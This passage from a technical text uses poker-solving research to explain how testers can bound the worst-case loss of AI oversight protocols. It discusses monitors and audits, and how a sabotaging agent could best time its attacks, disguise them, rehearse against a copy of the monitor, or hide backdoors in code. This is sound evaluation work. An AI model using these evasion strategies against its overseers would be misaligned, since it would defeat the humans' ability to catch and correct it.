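Testing a protocol against the worst case requires finding the adversary's best response. In the three-channel example, this meant comparing three numbers. A game with many moves and hidden information has too many plans to compare one by one, but sometimes a program can still find the best plan exactly. Researchers have done this for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. They had spent years ranking poker programs by their results against each other, so they could check how well those rankings matched the programs' worst-case losses.

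### The rules and the unit

At the start of each hand, one player puts in a forced bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three public cards then appear, then a fourth, then a fifth, with a round of betting after each step. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the other player's bet) or raise. "Limit" means that raises have a fixed size, and each round allows at most four bets. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand, made from the private and public cards, wins all the bets. The players swap seats after every hand.

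Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, called "units" below. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 units in one seat and 500 in the other, or 750 on average. Professionals aim to win at least 50.

Because the players swap seats, neither has an advantage across each pair of hands, so the game value is zero. A program's exploitability therefore equals its worst-case loss, which is the average amount a best response wins from it over the two seats.

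### Finding a best response by walking the tree

A game tree contains every possible sequence of deals and bets. Finding a best response requires the program's complete strategy, which is how often it would bet, call or fold with every hand in every situation. The best response can depend on that strategy, but not on the cards the program is holding. An adversary is in the same position if it knows the audit rates but not which items were drawn for audit today.

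*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) illustrates game trees with Kuhn poker, which is played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and there is a single betting round with a one-chip bet. Suppose the program under test acts first. It always bets with a king, bluffs with a jack a quarter of the time, and otherwise checks (passes without betting). If it checks with a jack and the opponent bets, it folds. Its opponent holds the queen.

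At each point in the game tree, the calculation keeps a reach probability for each card the program might hold. The king and the jack both start at 1/2. After a bet, the king stays at 1/2 and the jack falls to 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so its value is 2 × 1/8 − 2 × 1/2 = −0.75. Folding loses one chip against either card, so its value is −(1/8 + 1/2) = −0.625, which makes it the best response. Calling would be better if the program bluffed with more than a third of its jacks.

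The calculation then passes the values back up the tree. At the best responder's choices, it keeps the highest value, here −0.625. At the program's choices and at the deal, it adds the branches, because the reach probabilities already include their odds. The program checks only when it holds the jack, which has a reach probability of 3/8, and the queen then wins one chip. Holding the queen is therefore worth −0.625 + 0.375 = −0.25. Repeating this for the other cards and the other seat gives the program's exploitability.

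This method visits every state of the game once. Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> states, so this would take ten years at three billion states per second. In 2011, Johanson and colleagues cut the time to about a day while keeping the answer exact.

Their main change was to step through only the public events, which are the bets and the public cards. A player can hold up to 1,326 different pairs of private cards, but the opponent's pair is hidden from the program, so the program acts the same way against all of them. One lookup of its strategy can therefore serve every pair. Lookups are slow because a strategy may fill many gigabytes. The researchers estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

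They also found a quicker way to compare hands at the end. With all five public cards on the table, each player has 1,081 possible pairs, so checking every combination would take more than a million comparisons. Instead, the program sorts the pairs by strength and goes through the list once, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker or stronger. Two players can't hold the same card, so the program subtracts the opposing pairs that contain either of the player's own cards, then adds back the one pair it subtracted twice. This step runs 7.7 times faster than comparing every combination.

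The two of hearts is worth the same as the two of spades until the public cards make one suit more useful, so the calculation can also handle equivalent deals together. This makes the tree 21.5 times smaller, but it works only if the program under test also plays equivalent hands alike. Finally, the researchers split the tree at the first public cards into 24,570 parts that different processors can handle separately. Each part takes about four and a half minutes, for a total of 76 days on one processor or just over a day on 72.

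### Tournament results and exact losses

Some very simple programs were worse than folding every hand. One that always calls is exploitable for 1,163 units, and one that always raises is exploitable for 3,698.

The more useful test measured programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with their developers' permission. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) adds more match results to the original comparison. The University of Alberta entered two versions of its program, Hyperborean.

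| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Result against PULPO | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (run-off version) | −3 | 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll version) | −1 | 9 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 1 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 7 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | −32 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | – | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | −125 | 422 |

Rockhopper won the run-off event, which eliminates the weakest programs one by one. Four programs came within 9 units of it in direct play, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as the run-off version of Hyperborean, which finished third in the official results from Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group, CPRG (2010).

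PULPO was the second most exploitable program in the table, but it won the other event, which ranks programs by their total winnings against everyone. It did well against weak opponents, winning 125 units per hand from Littlerock compared with Rockhopper's 77, and it lost no more than 9 to any other program in the table. PULPO always took the same action in the same situation and, unlike the others, didn't aim for an unexploitable strategy. A well-informed opponent could exploit that predictability, but none had entered.

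High exploitability isn't an advantage in itself. In 2012, the program Slumbot won both events and was also the least exploitable of the four that Johanson measured, at 91 units. Johanson, Burch and colleagues (2013) point out in *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* that match results can even be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Ranking oversight protocols by their results against a collection of simulated attackers could have the same problems.

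### Training in a simplified game

The full game was too large for these programs' developers to solve, so most solved a smaller version, called an abstraction. They grouped similar hands into buckets and made the program play every hand in a bucket the same way. As computers improved, they used more buckets, expecting the programs to become less exploitable.

In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed that adding detail to the simplified game can make its solution more exploitable in the real game, which they call an abstraction pathology. They used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with two kings, two queens and two jacks. When neither player in the simplified game could tell a jack from a queen in their own hand, the solution was exploitable for 0.272 bets in the real game. When both players could tell all three ranks apart, this rose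 to 0.360.

They explain the cause with a small matrix game, which also works as an example of oversight. Suppose the overseer chooses between two review procedures and the adversary chooses among four attacks. The overseer's losses below are ten minus the payoffs in their game.

| Overseer's loss | Attack a | Attack b | Attack c | Attack d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
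| Procedure 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

A developer who knows only attacks a and b would find that any protocol using procedure 2 at least 5/8 of the time is optimal, with a loss of 3. Against all four attacks, these protocols have worst-case losses between 4.67 and 6.25. If the developer then discovers attack c and optimises again, the only solution is to use procedure 2 with probability 6/11. Considering the extra attack makes the protocol worse, raising its worst-case loss against all four attacks to 6.73, because attack d does more damage when the overseer uses procedure 1 more often.

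Waugh and colleagues expected such cases to be common in larger poker games too. But when Johanson and colleagues could measure exploitability in limit hold'em, larger abstractions gave less exploitable programs with all four ways of grouping hands that they tried. The exploitability of Alberta's own competition entries also fell, from 298 units in 2007 to 267 in 2008 and 135 in 2010. However, the 2011 comparison leaves out the 2009 entry, which Bowling and colleagues put at 441. Its developers had solved the simplified game in separate fragments, a method that allowed a much finer abstraction but gave no guarantee about exploitability.

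Training the programs for longer could also make them more exploitable in the real game. They learned by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which two strategies play each other repeatedly and shift towards the actions that would have earned more. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports results for two simplified versions of the game, called abstractions, of about the same size. With one, exploitability in the real game fell to 277 units in the first 45 minutes and then rose to 305. With the other, it fell to 241 within an hour and then rose to 289. Exploitability in the simplified game kept falling throughout.

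The researchers compare this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. The opponent in training could see only the buckets, so it couldn't exploit every mistake. Longer training probably fitted the strategy more closely to that limited opponent and left it less protected against a better-informed one. Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014) point out more generally, in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, that simplifying other players' view of a game builds in assumptions about how they act.

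The remedy is to simplify only the program's side of the game. Waugh and colleagues prove that if the opponent keeps all its options, a finer abstraction for the program never makes its solution more exploitable. Storing such an opponent's full strategy for limit hold'em would take 140 terabytes of memory. The 2012 paper avoids storing it by computing best responses during training for one part of the game at a time and then discarding them. It uses ordinary CFR for the opponent's early decisions. With the same two abstractions, exploitability fell to 93 and 61 units. A strategy small enough to fit on a floppy disk had an exploitability of 176, lower than that of five of the seven programs from 2010.

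These less exploitable strategies still lost to the ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstractions by 17 to 26 units. A developer who chose between them by direct matches would have picked the strategy that was three to five times as exploitable. A developer could make the same mistake by training a monitor against a simulated attacker with a short list of tricks and then using that attacker to decide when to stop training. The score would keep improving even if the monitor was getting worse against other attacks.

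### Full knowledge of the strategy

An opponent would need to know a program's complete strategy to win the full amount. Johanson and colleagues say that an opponent without this knowledge would be unlikely to win 135 units per hand even from the least exploitable program they measured.

Luck alone makes the strategy hard to learn from play. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5,000 units. Even an opponent already playing the perfect response to this program would need roughly 5,300 hands before a 95 percent confidence interval for its winnings excluded zero. An opponent still looking for that response would have to try many alternatives, often without seeing the program's cards because the hand ended in a fold. An AI agent that can rehearse against a copy of the monitor avoids much of this difficulty, which therefore protects an overseer much less.

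### The solved game

In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, is exploitable for 0.986 units. They set the threshold for "essentially solved" at about one unit because someone who played the perfect response for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

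Cepheus learned with CFR+, a version of CFR that doesn't let an action's record fall below zero, so an action that did badly early in training can return as soon as it becomes useful. The calculation covered the full game without buckets, ran for 68.5 days on a computer cluster, and used 900 core-years.

With Cepheus, the researchers could test older programs against a nearly perfect opponent.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
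|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |

The 2009 program lost slightly less to Cepheus than its predecessor did, although it was far more exploitable. Measuring such small losses required long matches. Bowling and colleagues calculate that an ordinary match of 100,000 hands would have a margin of error of 31 units, larger than any loss in the table.

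Cepheus plays almost perfectly but doesn't adapt to its opponent, so in a test it would be a very strong scripted adversary. An equilibrium strategy limits a player's losses but isn't designed to exploit the opponent's mistakes. In the three-channel example, a test against the adversary's equilibrium strategy would give the best and worst protocols the same score.

### Oversight problems small enough for an exact answer

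Checking a strategy takes much less computation than finding an optimal one. For limit hold'em, the check took 76 processor-days and the solution took 900 core-years, about 4,000 times as much. An overseer may therefore be able to calculate a protocol's worst-case loss exactly even if it can't calculate the best protocol.

To do so, the tester has to be able to list the adversary's options, know how likely the protocol is to respond in each way, and put a number on each outcome. Rules for audits and suspensions can meet these conditions. Suppose an agent delivers 20 batches of work. In each batch it can try a large attack, which does 10 units of damage and has a 50 percent chance of being caught, or a small one, which does 1 unit of damage and has a 5 percent chance. The overseer stops a caught attack before it does damage and suspends the agent for good. If $V_n$ is the most damage the agent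 can expect to do with $n$ batches left, then

$$V_n=\max\{\,0.5\,(10+V_{n-1}),\;\;0.95\,(1+V_{n-1})\,\},\qquad V_0=0.$$

Doing nothing is never better, so the formula leaves it out. Working upwards from $V_1=5$ shows that the best response is to make small attacks in the first 16 batches and large ones in the last four, for an expected loss of 14.8. A script that always makes large attacks causes a loss of 10.0, and one that always makes small attacks causes 12.2. A tester who ran both scripts and reported the worse result would understate the worst-case loss by 2.6.

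This calculation is short because only the number of remaining batches matters. If the protocol responded to the whole history, the tree would grow quickly. Each batch can continue in 42 ways, because the attacker chooses one of 20 kinds of attack or does nothing, and an alarm either follows or doesn't. Eight batches then give about 10<sup>13</sup> histories, close to the number of distinct decision points in limit hold'em once equivalent hands are combined. A tester can combine histories that the protocol treats alike, as the poker researchers did with suits, but has to check that the protocol does treat them alike. A human reviewer who becomes suspicious after two odd submissions might respond differently to histories that the tester has combined.

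Attacks written as free text or code are far too numerous for this method. The competition version of no-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, has about 10<sup>160</sup> distinct decision points, and Johanson considers solving it directly entirely infeasible for now. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary can write about as many different 34-token texts.

The tester can still calculate the worst case for the audit and suspension rules, using estimated chances of catching each kind of attack. The answer is exact only for a simplified game, and it can be badly wrong if the estimates come from scripted attacks. In the 20-batch example, suppose the agent finds a disguise that lowers the chance of catching a large attack from 50 to 30 percent. Its best response is now to make large attacks throughout, and the expected loss rises from 14.8 to 23.3. The tester has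 to search for such a disguise to find out whether one exists.

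## Estimating the worst case with search and trained adversaries

Once the tester has fixed the overseer's protocol, looking for such a disguise, or for any better attack, is an optimisation problem with a single decision-maker. The protocol reacts to each submission with set probabilities and doesn't try to outwit anyone. As Timbers and colleagues point out, this means the tester can use any standard method for training a single agent. If the search returns an attack $\hat y$ against the protocol $x$, then

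$$L(x,\hat y)\le W(x).$$

The worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss from any attack the tester finds, however the tester finds it. If a search finds an attack that causes a loss of 4, the worst case is at least 4, but how much higher it might be is unknown. A search that finds no attack proves very little about the worst case, because it may have missed one.

The inequality holds only if the attacker is limited to the information the threat model allows. In the three-channel game, an attacker that saw each audit draw in advance would inflict a loss of 6.8 on the 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 protocol. That is above the worst-case loss of 5.4, so it can't be a lower bound on it. It is easy to give the attacker extra information by mistake in code, because the program running the test has access to both players' private information.

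### Looking one action ahead in no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em is far too large to compute an exact best response, so for years researchers could compare no-limit programs only through matches. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, an attack that takes little compute. It requires access to the target program's strategy and plays hands against the target, calculating each decision as it comes up instead of working out a full strategy of its own.

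At the start of a hand, the attack gives equal probability to every pair of cards the target could hold. Each time the target acts, the attack multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the target would have acted that way with those cards, then rescales the results to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the probabilities are exact because the attacker knows the target's strategy.

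On its own turn, the attack goes through a list of possible actions and estimates what each is worth if nobody bets again. Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $c$ the cost of calling and $w$ the chance of winning. Calling is then worth $wP-(1-w)c$. For a raise of $a$ chips, the attack also calculates the chance $f$ that the target folds, and its own chance $w'$ of beating the hands that don't fold:

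$$U(\text{raise})=fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\big].$$

It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is positive.

Suppose the target is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and it checks with 20 percent of its strong hands and 80 percent of its weak ones. After a check, the probability of a strong hand falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20 percent. The pot holds 10 chips, and the attacker has poor cards that would win 20 percent of the time, all against weak hands, so checking is worth 2 chips. If the target would respond to a bet of 10 chips by folding every weak hand and calling with every strong one, betting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 chips, so the attacker bluffs.

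Some programs choose their moves by random sampling and can't output exact probabilities. For these programs, Lisý and Bowling estimate the probabilities from many samples and have the target draw its actual move separately. The attacker gets no extra information about that move, so its winnings are still a valid lower bound.

The three best programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished less than 24 units apart in their matches. Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third of them, Slumbot and Act1, and two older versions of Alberta's Hyperborean. All four group similar hands into buckets. Each was exploitable for more than 3,180 units, with 97.5 percent confidence. That is over four times the 750 units a player loses by folding every hand.

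The table gives the attack's winnings in units. In the last column, the attack only checked and called in the first two of the four betting rounds.

| Target | Fold or call only | 56 bet sizes, from round 1 | 56 bet sizes, from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

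The attacker did far better when it waited before betting. When it bet from the start, it put in too many chips before it had learned much about the target's cards, or it made the target fold while the pot was still small. A tester who tried only this version might have concluded that Hyperborean was safer than folding every hand. Against both Hyperborean programs, this version did worse than one that could only fold or call, even though it could also make those moves.

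The weaker attack also ranks the programs incorrectly. Act1 looks like the most exploitable program when the attack bets from the first round and the least exploitable when it waits. Even the higher figures are lower bounds, so the true order could differ from both rankings. A tester who compares two oversight protocols by how well one attacker does against each could easily choose the worse protocol.

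A greedy attacker would also mislead a tester in the 20-batch example. It looks only one batch ahead, comparing an expected damage of 0.5 × 10 = 5 from a large attack with 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from a small one, so it chooses the large attack every time. Its total expected damage is 10.0, well below the true worst case of 14.8. Forbidding large attacks until the last four batches, much like making the poker attack wait, raises the expected damage to 14.8.

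Lisý and Bowling also report a case where local best response clearly failed. They tested a program that distinguishes every hand but considers only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. An exact best response limited to the same four actions wins 90 units, but local best response lost 536. That is still a valid lower bound, but someone who saw only this result might have thought the program very hard to beat.

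The attack waited until the third round in that test. When it waited just as long but could choose from 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403. The program had to treat each unfamiliar bet as the familiar one nearest in size, and it did this badly. An attack on a monitor may similarly fail because it uses only the kinds of sabotage that the monitor's developers anticipated.

### Training an attacker against a frozen target

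Local best response relies on a poker rule of thumb that players will check and call to the end. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network so that their method, approximate best response, would work in almost any two-player zero-sum game. They freeze the program under test and train an attacker against it, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its program for chess and Go.

Before each move, the attacker simulates many ways the game could continue. Each simulation first draws the target's hidden cards from their exact probabilities, given the target's play so far. It then follows promising moves, guided by the network, until the game ends or it reaches a position whose value the network estimates. The attacker chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. The researchers train the network to predict these choices and the final result, so later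 searches start from better predictions.

In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough for an exact calculation, approximate best response found between 86 and 99.6 percent of the true NashConv. For Leduc poker, it takes 150 seconds and the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds, so the method is useful only where the exact calculation is impossible.

Chess was harder to attack. The researchers trained their own version of AlphaZero and saved copies during training. Their attacker learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 steps, but not those saved after 100,000 steps or more. The researchers suspect that the attacker never won a game against the later copies and so had no wins to learn from.

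Those later copies were far from perfect. The finished program could beat the chess program Stockfish at level 5 but no higher, so an ordinary chess program would probably have been a better attacker. Three separate runs gave similar results, so repeating the experiment didn't reveal the problem.

This difficulty grows quickly as successes become rarer. If an untrained attacker succeeds once in a million attempts and the tester allows 10,000, the chance of seeing even one success is about 1 percent. A strong oversight protocol could easily make successes this rare, and the training record would then look much the same whether the protocol had no weakness or one that was hard to find.

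In Go, the attacker learned to win, though it took longer when the target searched more before each move. Many computer versions of Go leave dead stones on the board when they count the score. The attacker exploited this by steering the target into passing in positions that the target wrongly rated as certain wins. Human players would have removed the dead stones, and the target would have won. The attack is valid under the rules the researchers used, but a tester still has to ask whether such an attack would work outside the test. The same question came up with later attacks on Go programs.

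Using an already excellent opponent instead of training one can greatly underestimate the worst case. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues tested a nearly optimal strategy against an agent so weak that its NashConv was higher than that of random play. The strategy won only 30 percent of the available reward. In Liar's Dice, a nearly optimal strategy won 87 percent. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, picked the equilibrium strategy that does best against a random player in Leduc poker. It achieved 32.6 percent of the gain from a best response.

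A company that tests its monitor against its strongest model, but doesn't let that model study the monitor, may measure only a fraction of the damage that an attacker's best response to the monitor would do.

### Newer attacks and recent practice

Milec and colleagues also developed an attack called continual depth-limited best response. It searches a chosen number of actions ahead, then uses a value function to estimate what the rest of the game is worth if both sides play it well. The same value function works for every target, so the attacker needs no new training when the target changes.

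With an accurate value function, this attack always wins at least the game value, because it doesn't rely on the opponent's mistakes beyond the point where its search stops. Local best response has no such guarantee, which is why it could lose 536 units to an exploitable program.

The researchers compared the methods on a newer version of Slumbot, using the same four betting actions. Approximate best response won 1,259 units, local best response 1,388 and the new attack 1,774. Making local best response wait for two rounds, which had worked well in 2016, no longer helped. Looking further ahead didn't always improve the new attack, because a deeper search can find and exploit an early mistake and so steer the game away from a much larger one later.

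Researchers studying other games now use trained attackers alongside ordinary matches. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) tested Solly, a program that plays a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, against several kinds of opponent.

| Opponent | Hands | Solly's share of wins | Solly's winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | 19 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% | 9 |
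| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −4 |
| Trained attacker | 1,000 | 44% | −12 |

If Solly had been tested only against the two language models, it would have looked hard to beat. The result against people adds little because the winnings have a standard error of 10. The trained attacker's advantage, however, is about four times its standard error of 3.

Dewey and colleagues describe the attacker's score as a lower bound, and they checked it in two ways. An attacker network with layers four times as large did no better. In the three-player version, they also trained attackers against earlier copies of Solly. These attackers won about 1 unit per round from a barely trained copy but only about 0.25 from more advanced ones. The method could therefore find large weaknesses when they existed, which makes the lower score against the later copies more believable.

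They also tried newer language models, all of which did worse than Solly when playing unaided. Most improved when given Solly's own move probabilities at each decision, and some came out ahead. Simply following those probabilities should produce an even match. A copy of the target may therefore be a good starting point for an attacker, since it wins often enough to have something to learn from. To fix their chess failure, Timbers and colleagues similarly suggest first training the attacker's network on games that the target plays against itself.

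The gap between match results and worst-case results remains large in no-limit poker. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a program that played level with Slumbot over 900,000 hands, winning 13.5 units per hand with a margin of error of 36.7. Local best response apparently won about 1,623 units per hand from the same program. (The paper gives the figure as −1,622.7, alongside the program's own match results.)

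### Making a failed attack informative

How much a failed search should reassure the tester depends on how often the attacker finds weaknesses that are really there. Suppose the tester thinks there is an even chance that a protocol has a serious weakness, and that the attacker finds such weaknesses 70 percent of the time. After one failed search, the chance of a weakness is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.3}{0.5\times0.3+0.5}\approx 23\text{ percent}.$$

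If three searches failed independently, the chance of an undetected weakness would fall below 3 percent. But if the attacker always misses the same 30 percent of weaknesses, that chance stays at 23 percent however often the tester repeats the search. The chess experiment was probably closer to the second case, since every run began without a way to win.

The tester can estimate the detection rate by planting weaknesses whose value is known. Lisý and Bowling did something similar with a player who calls every bet. The best response to this player is to wait until all the cards are out and bet everything when the chance of winning is above one half. The attacker therefore bets in half of all hands, winning three quarters of those bets and losing the rest. Its average gain is a quarter of its stack, or 50 big blinds per hand with a stack of 200. Local best response won 34 when it could bet from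 the first round and 49 when it had to wait until the third, so even this simple target showed that early betting lowered the estimate.

Testers can compare an attacker's performance across targets by dividing its winnings by the exact best-response value. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports this fraction for simple poker opponents. It leaves out a nearly optimal opponent because even a perfect attacker could win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it, which is too little to distinguish from noise. Testers who plant weaknesses in a target therefore need to make them large enough to measure.

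An overseer could make the monitor ignore changes to one kind of file, or lower the audit rate after a quiet week, and see whether the attacker notices. The overseer could also test the attacker on a small game with an exact solution. In the 20-batch example, an attacker that settles on small attacks throughout achieves 12.2 of the possible 14.8, or 82 percent, because it hasn't learned to save large attacks for the end.

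The planted weaknesses also need to differ from one another. Timbers and colleagues ran both older attacks on three very simple hold'em players and compared the results with the exact values.

| Target | Approximate best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response does well against the player who always calls because it assumes exactly that behaviour. Beating the random player takes planning several steps ahead, which local best response doesn't do. Neither method would be a reliable test by itself, but the better of the two results is at least 98.9 percent in every row.

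The best result from any valid attack is still a lower bound on the worst case, so adding another search method can only improve the estimate, apart from sampling error. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) build this idea into training by keeping several candidate best responses and using whichever does best. They found that one candidate could dominate early and leave the others no chance to improve, so they kept training all of them but gave more weight to those that ranked higher. A tester running several language-model attackers could similarly reserve some of the budget for approaches that start badly.

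A single weak attacker can also make progress look clearer than it is. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) reports two results for each program that plays the board game Diplomacy, one from an attacker using only a few samples of the program's play and one from the best attacker found. Programs trained with two of the new methods were less exploitable than an older program when tested with the few-sample attacker, but the comparison was less clear with the best attacker.

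Restarting a search helps mainly when the runs have different starting points. In an oversight test, one run could start from a copy of the honest agent, another from the best scripted attack and a third from an attack that worked on a different monitor. Repeating the same search with a new random seed would help if the first run was unlucky, but not if the search consistently misses certain attacks.

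If a protocol resists every attack, the tester can start with an easier version. The first version might have no monitor, and the next a monitor with a high alarm threshold, which is then gradually lowered to its real setting. At each stage, the search starts from the attacks that worked at the previous one. The tester could also reward the attacker for lowering the monitor's suspicion score even when the attack fails, so that the attacker can learn before its first success. If the attacker can't beat even the version without a monitor, its failure against the full protocol isn't evidence that the monitor works.

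It is sometimes clear from the results alone that a search for the worst case has failed. Kubíček and colleagues trained attackers to estimate exploitability in a resource-allocation game and got some negative values. True exploitability can't be negative, so those attackers had missed the best response. Training them took up to 12 hours, compared with less than 4 for the strategies under test, so giving the attacker more training time than the defender didn't guarantee that it would find the best response. In oversight, the corresponding warning sign is a trained attacker that does less damage than an attack already in the script.

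### Upper bounds on the worst-case loss

An attack that passes all these checks still gives only a lower bound. An upper bound has to cover attacks that nobody has tried. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) shows how to get one without exploring the whole game. The tester needs limits on how good or bad the outcome of each unexplored branch could be. The tester then calculates the adversary's best response, assuming that the adversary gets the best outcome those limits allow on every unexplored branch. The result is an upper bound because the adversary's true best response can't do better.

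Suppose the three-channel company discovers a fourth channel, D, which the 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 protocol never audits and nobody has tested. If access controls limit the damage in D to 5, the worst-case loss is still exactly 5.4, because the adversary does better by attacking B. Exploring D is then unnecessary. If the limit is 12, the tester knows only that the worst case is between 5.4 and 12, so exploring D is worthwhile.

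Zhang and Sandholm apply this reasoning to both players. Their certificate consists of the explored part of the game, a strategy for each player, and a proven limit on how much either player could gain by switching strategies. Checking it takes time proportional to the size of the explored part rather than the whole game. If the tester has to estimate chance events by sampling, the limit holds with high probability instead of certainty.

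The explored part can be very small. In a game where both players see everything, moves alternate and chance plays no role, a certificate's size may be only about the square root of the number of possible endings, or a million for a game with a trillion endings. Zhang and Sandholm also found small certificates in experiments with large games with hidden information, and even in some infinite ones.

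But they prove that other games have no small certificate. Their example is a repeated guessing game in which one player learns the other's choice after every round and the other learns nothing. Even an approximate certificate must include nearly the whole game when the permitted error is small. Some oversight problems have a similar structure. For example, an agent may see which of its past submissions the overseer audited, while the overseer never learns which unaudited submissions contained sabotage.

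A more basic obstacle in AI oversight is that the bounds on unexplored branches are usually too loose. There are far too many possible code changes to test them all, so the tester may have to assume that any untested change does the maximum damage and always escapes notice. The upper bound is then the maximum damage, which the tester already knew. Zhang and Sandholm note that sampling can't help if the damage has no limit, because a branch with an infinite expected loss could be so rare that it never appears in the samples. Access controls that cap the harm from any one submission therefore make the protocol easier to evaluate as well as safer.

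Another way to get an upper bound is to give the adversary more knowledge than it really has and solve the easier game that results. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) does this in a program for competitive Pokémon battles, whose search assumes that the opponent knows the program's hidden team choices. This greatly simplifies the calculation and can only make the program's position look worse than it is. In the three-channel game, the loss of 6.8 against an attacker that sees the audit draw is likewise an upper bound on the true worst-case loss of 5.4. The tester has to be sure that every simplification favours the adversary.

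Some methods for designing a protocol also come with a bound. Restricted Nash responses, which minimise a weighted sum of the loss against a model and the worst-case loss, are one example. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the model $m$, comparing the solution $x$ with the optimal worst-case protocol gives

$$E(x)\le\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\big[v-L(x,m)\big].$$

With $\alpha=0.3$ and the script that always attacks A, the solution audits A two thirds of the time and B one third. It loses 3.33 against the script, compared with a game value of 3.87, so its exploitability is at most 0.23. Its actual exploitability is 0.13. Milec and colleagues prove a similar bound for games that are too large to solve in one piece, with extra terms that grow with the errors in the value function. If the value function is a neural network, the size of those errors may be unknown. Kubíček and colleagues prove a bound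 that avoids this problem, but only for a class of games in which neither player needs to randomise.

In machine learning, certified robustness means a proof that no change to an input within a stated distance can alter a model's output. For an image classifier, the distance might be a limit on how much each pixel can change. A similar certificate for a monitor would give a true upper bound on what small edits to a submission could achieve. But an agent hiding a backdoor can rename every variable, spread the code across several files or write a different backdoor. A distance large enough to include all of these would also include much honest code, which the monitor should treat differently.

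Random audits give a cruder bound that holds however well an attack fools the monitor. Suppose each change independently has a 5 percent chance of being sent to a thorough human review, the review catches at least 80 percent of attacks of every kind, and the first catch permanently ends the agent's access. Every attack then has at least a 4 percent chance of being caught. The expected number of successful attacks before the first catch is at most 0.96/0.04 = 24, and if access controls cap the damage at 10 units per attack, the expected loss is at most 240 units. But the 80 percent has to hold even for the attack that reviewers find hardest to spot. Tests on known attacks can't guarantee that, and a search for harder ones can only show that the true figure is lower.

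## Training overseer and adversary in alternation

When a test finds a successful attack, the company will probably change its protocol, and the adversary can then look for a new attack. A single best response shows where the old protocol was weak, but not whether the new one is better. In the three-channel game, the best response to the 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 protocol is to attack B, for a loss of 5.4. The overseer's best reply to that attack is to audit B every time. This cuts the loss from the known attack to 0 but raises the worst-case loss to 10, because the overseer no longer audits A.

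If each side keeps responding to the other's latest choice, their choices cycle. The overseer audits B, so the adversary attacks A. The overseer then audits A, so the adversary returns to B. A tester who measured the loss after each of the overseer's changes would always get 0, while one who measured after each of the adversary's changes would get 10 and 6 in turn. Neither tester could tell from these results that the overseer could hold the worst-case loss to 3.87.

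Training an overseer and an adversary in alternation can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player who learns to beat rock plays paper, the next learns to beat paper and plays scissors, and the next plays rock. Each new player beats the previous one every time, which looks like steady progress, but after three rounds the training is back where it started. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that such replies can't converge in any game whose equilibrium requires randomising, because each reply is a single fixed plan.

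Players can avoid these cycles by training against earlier opponents as well as the latest one. The main algorithms differ in how much weight they give each earlier opponent.

### Fictitious play, double oracle and PSRO

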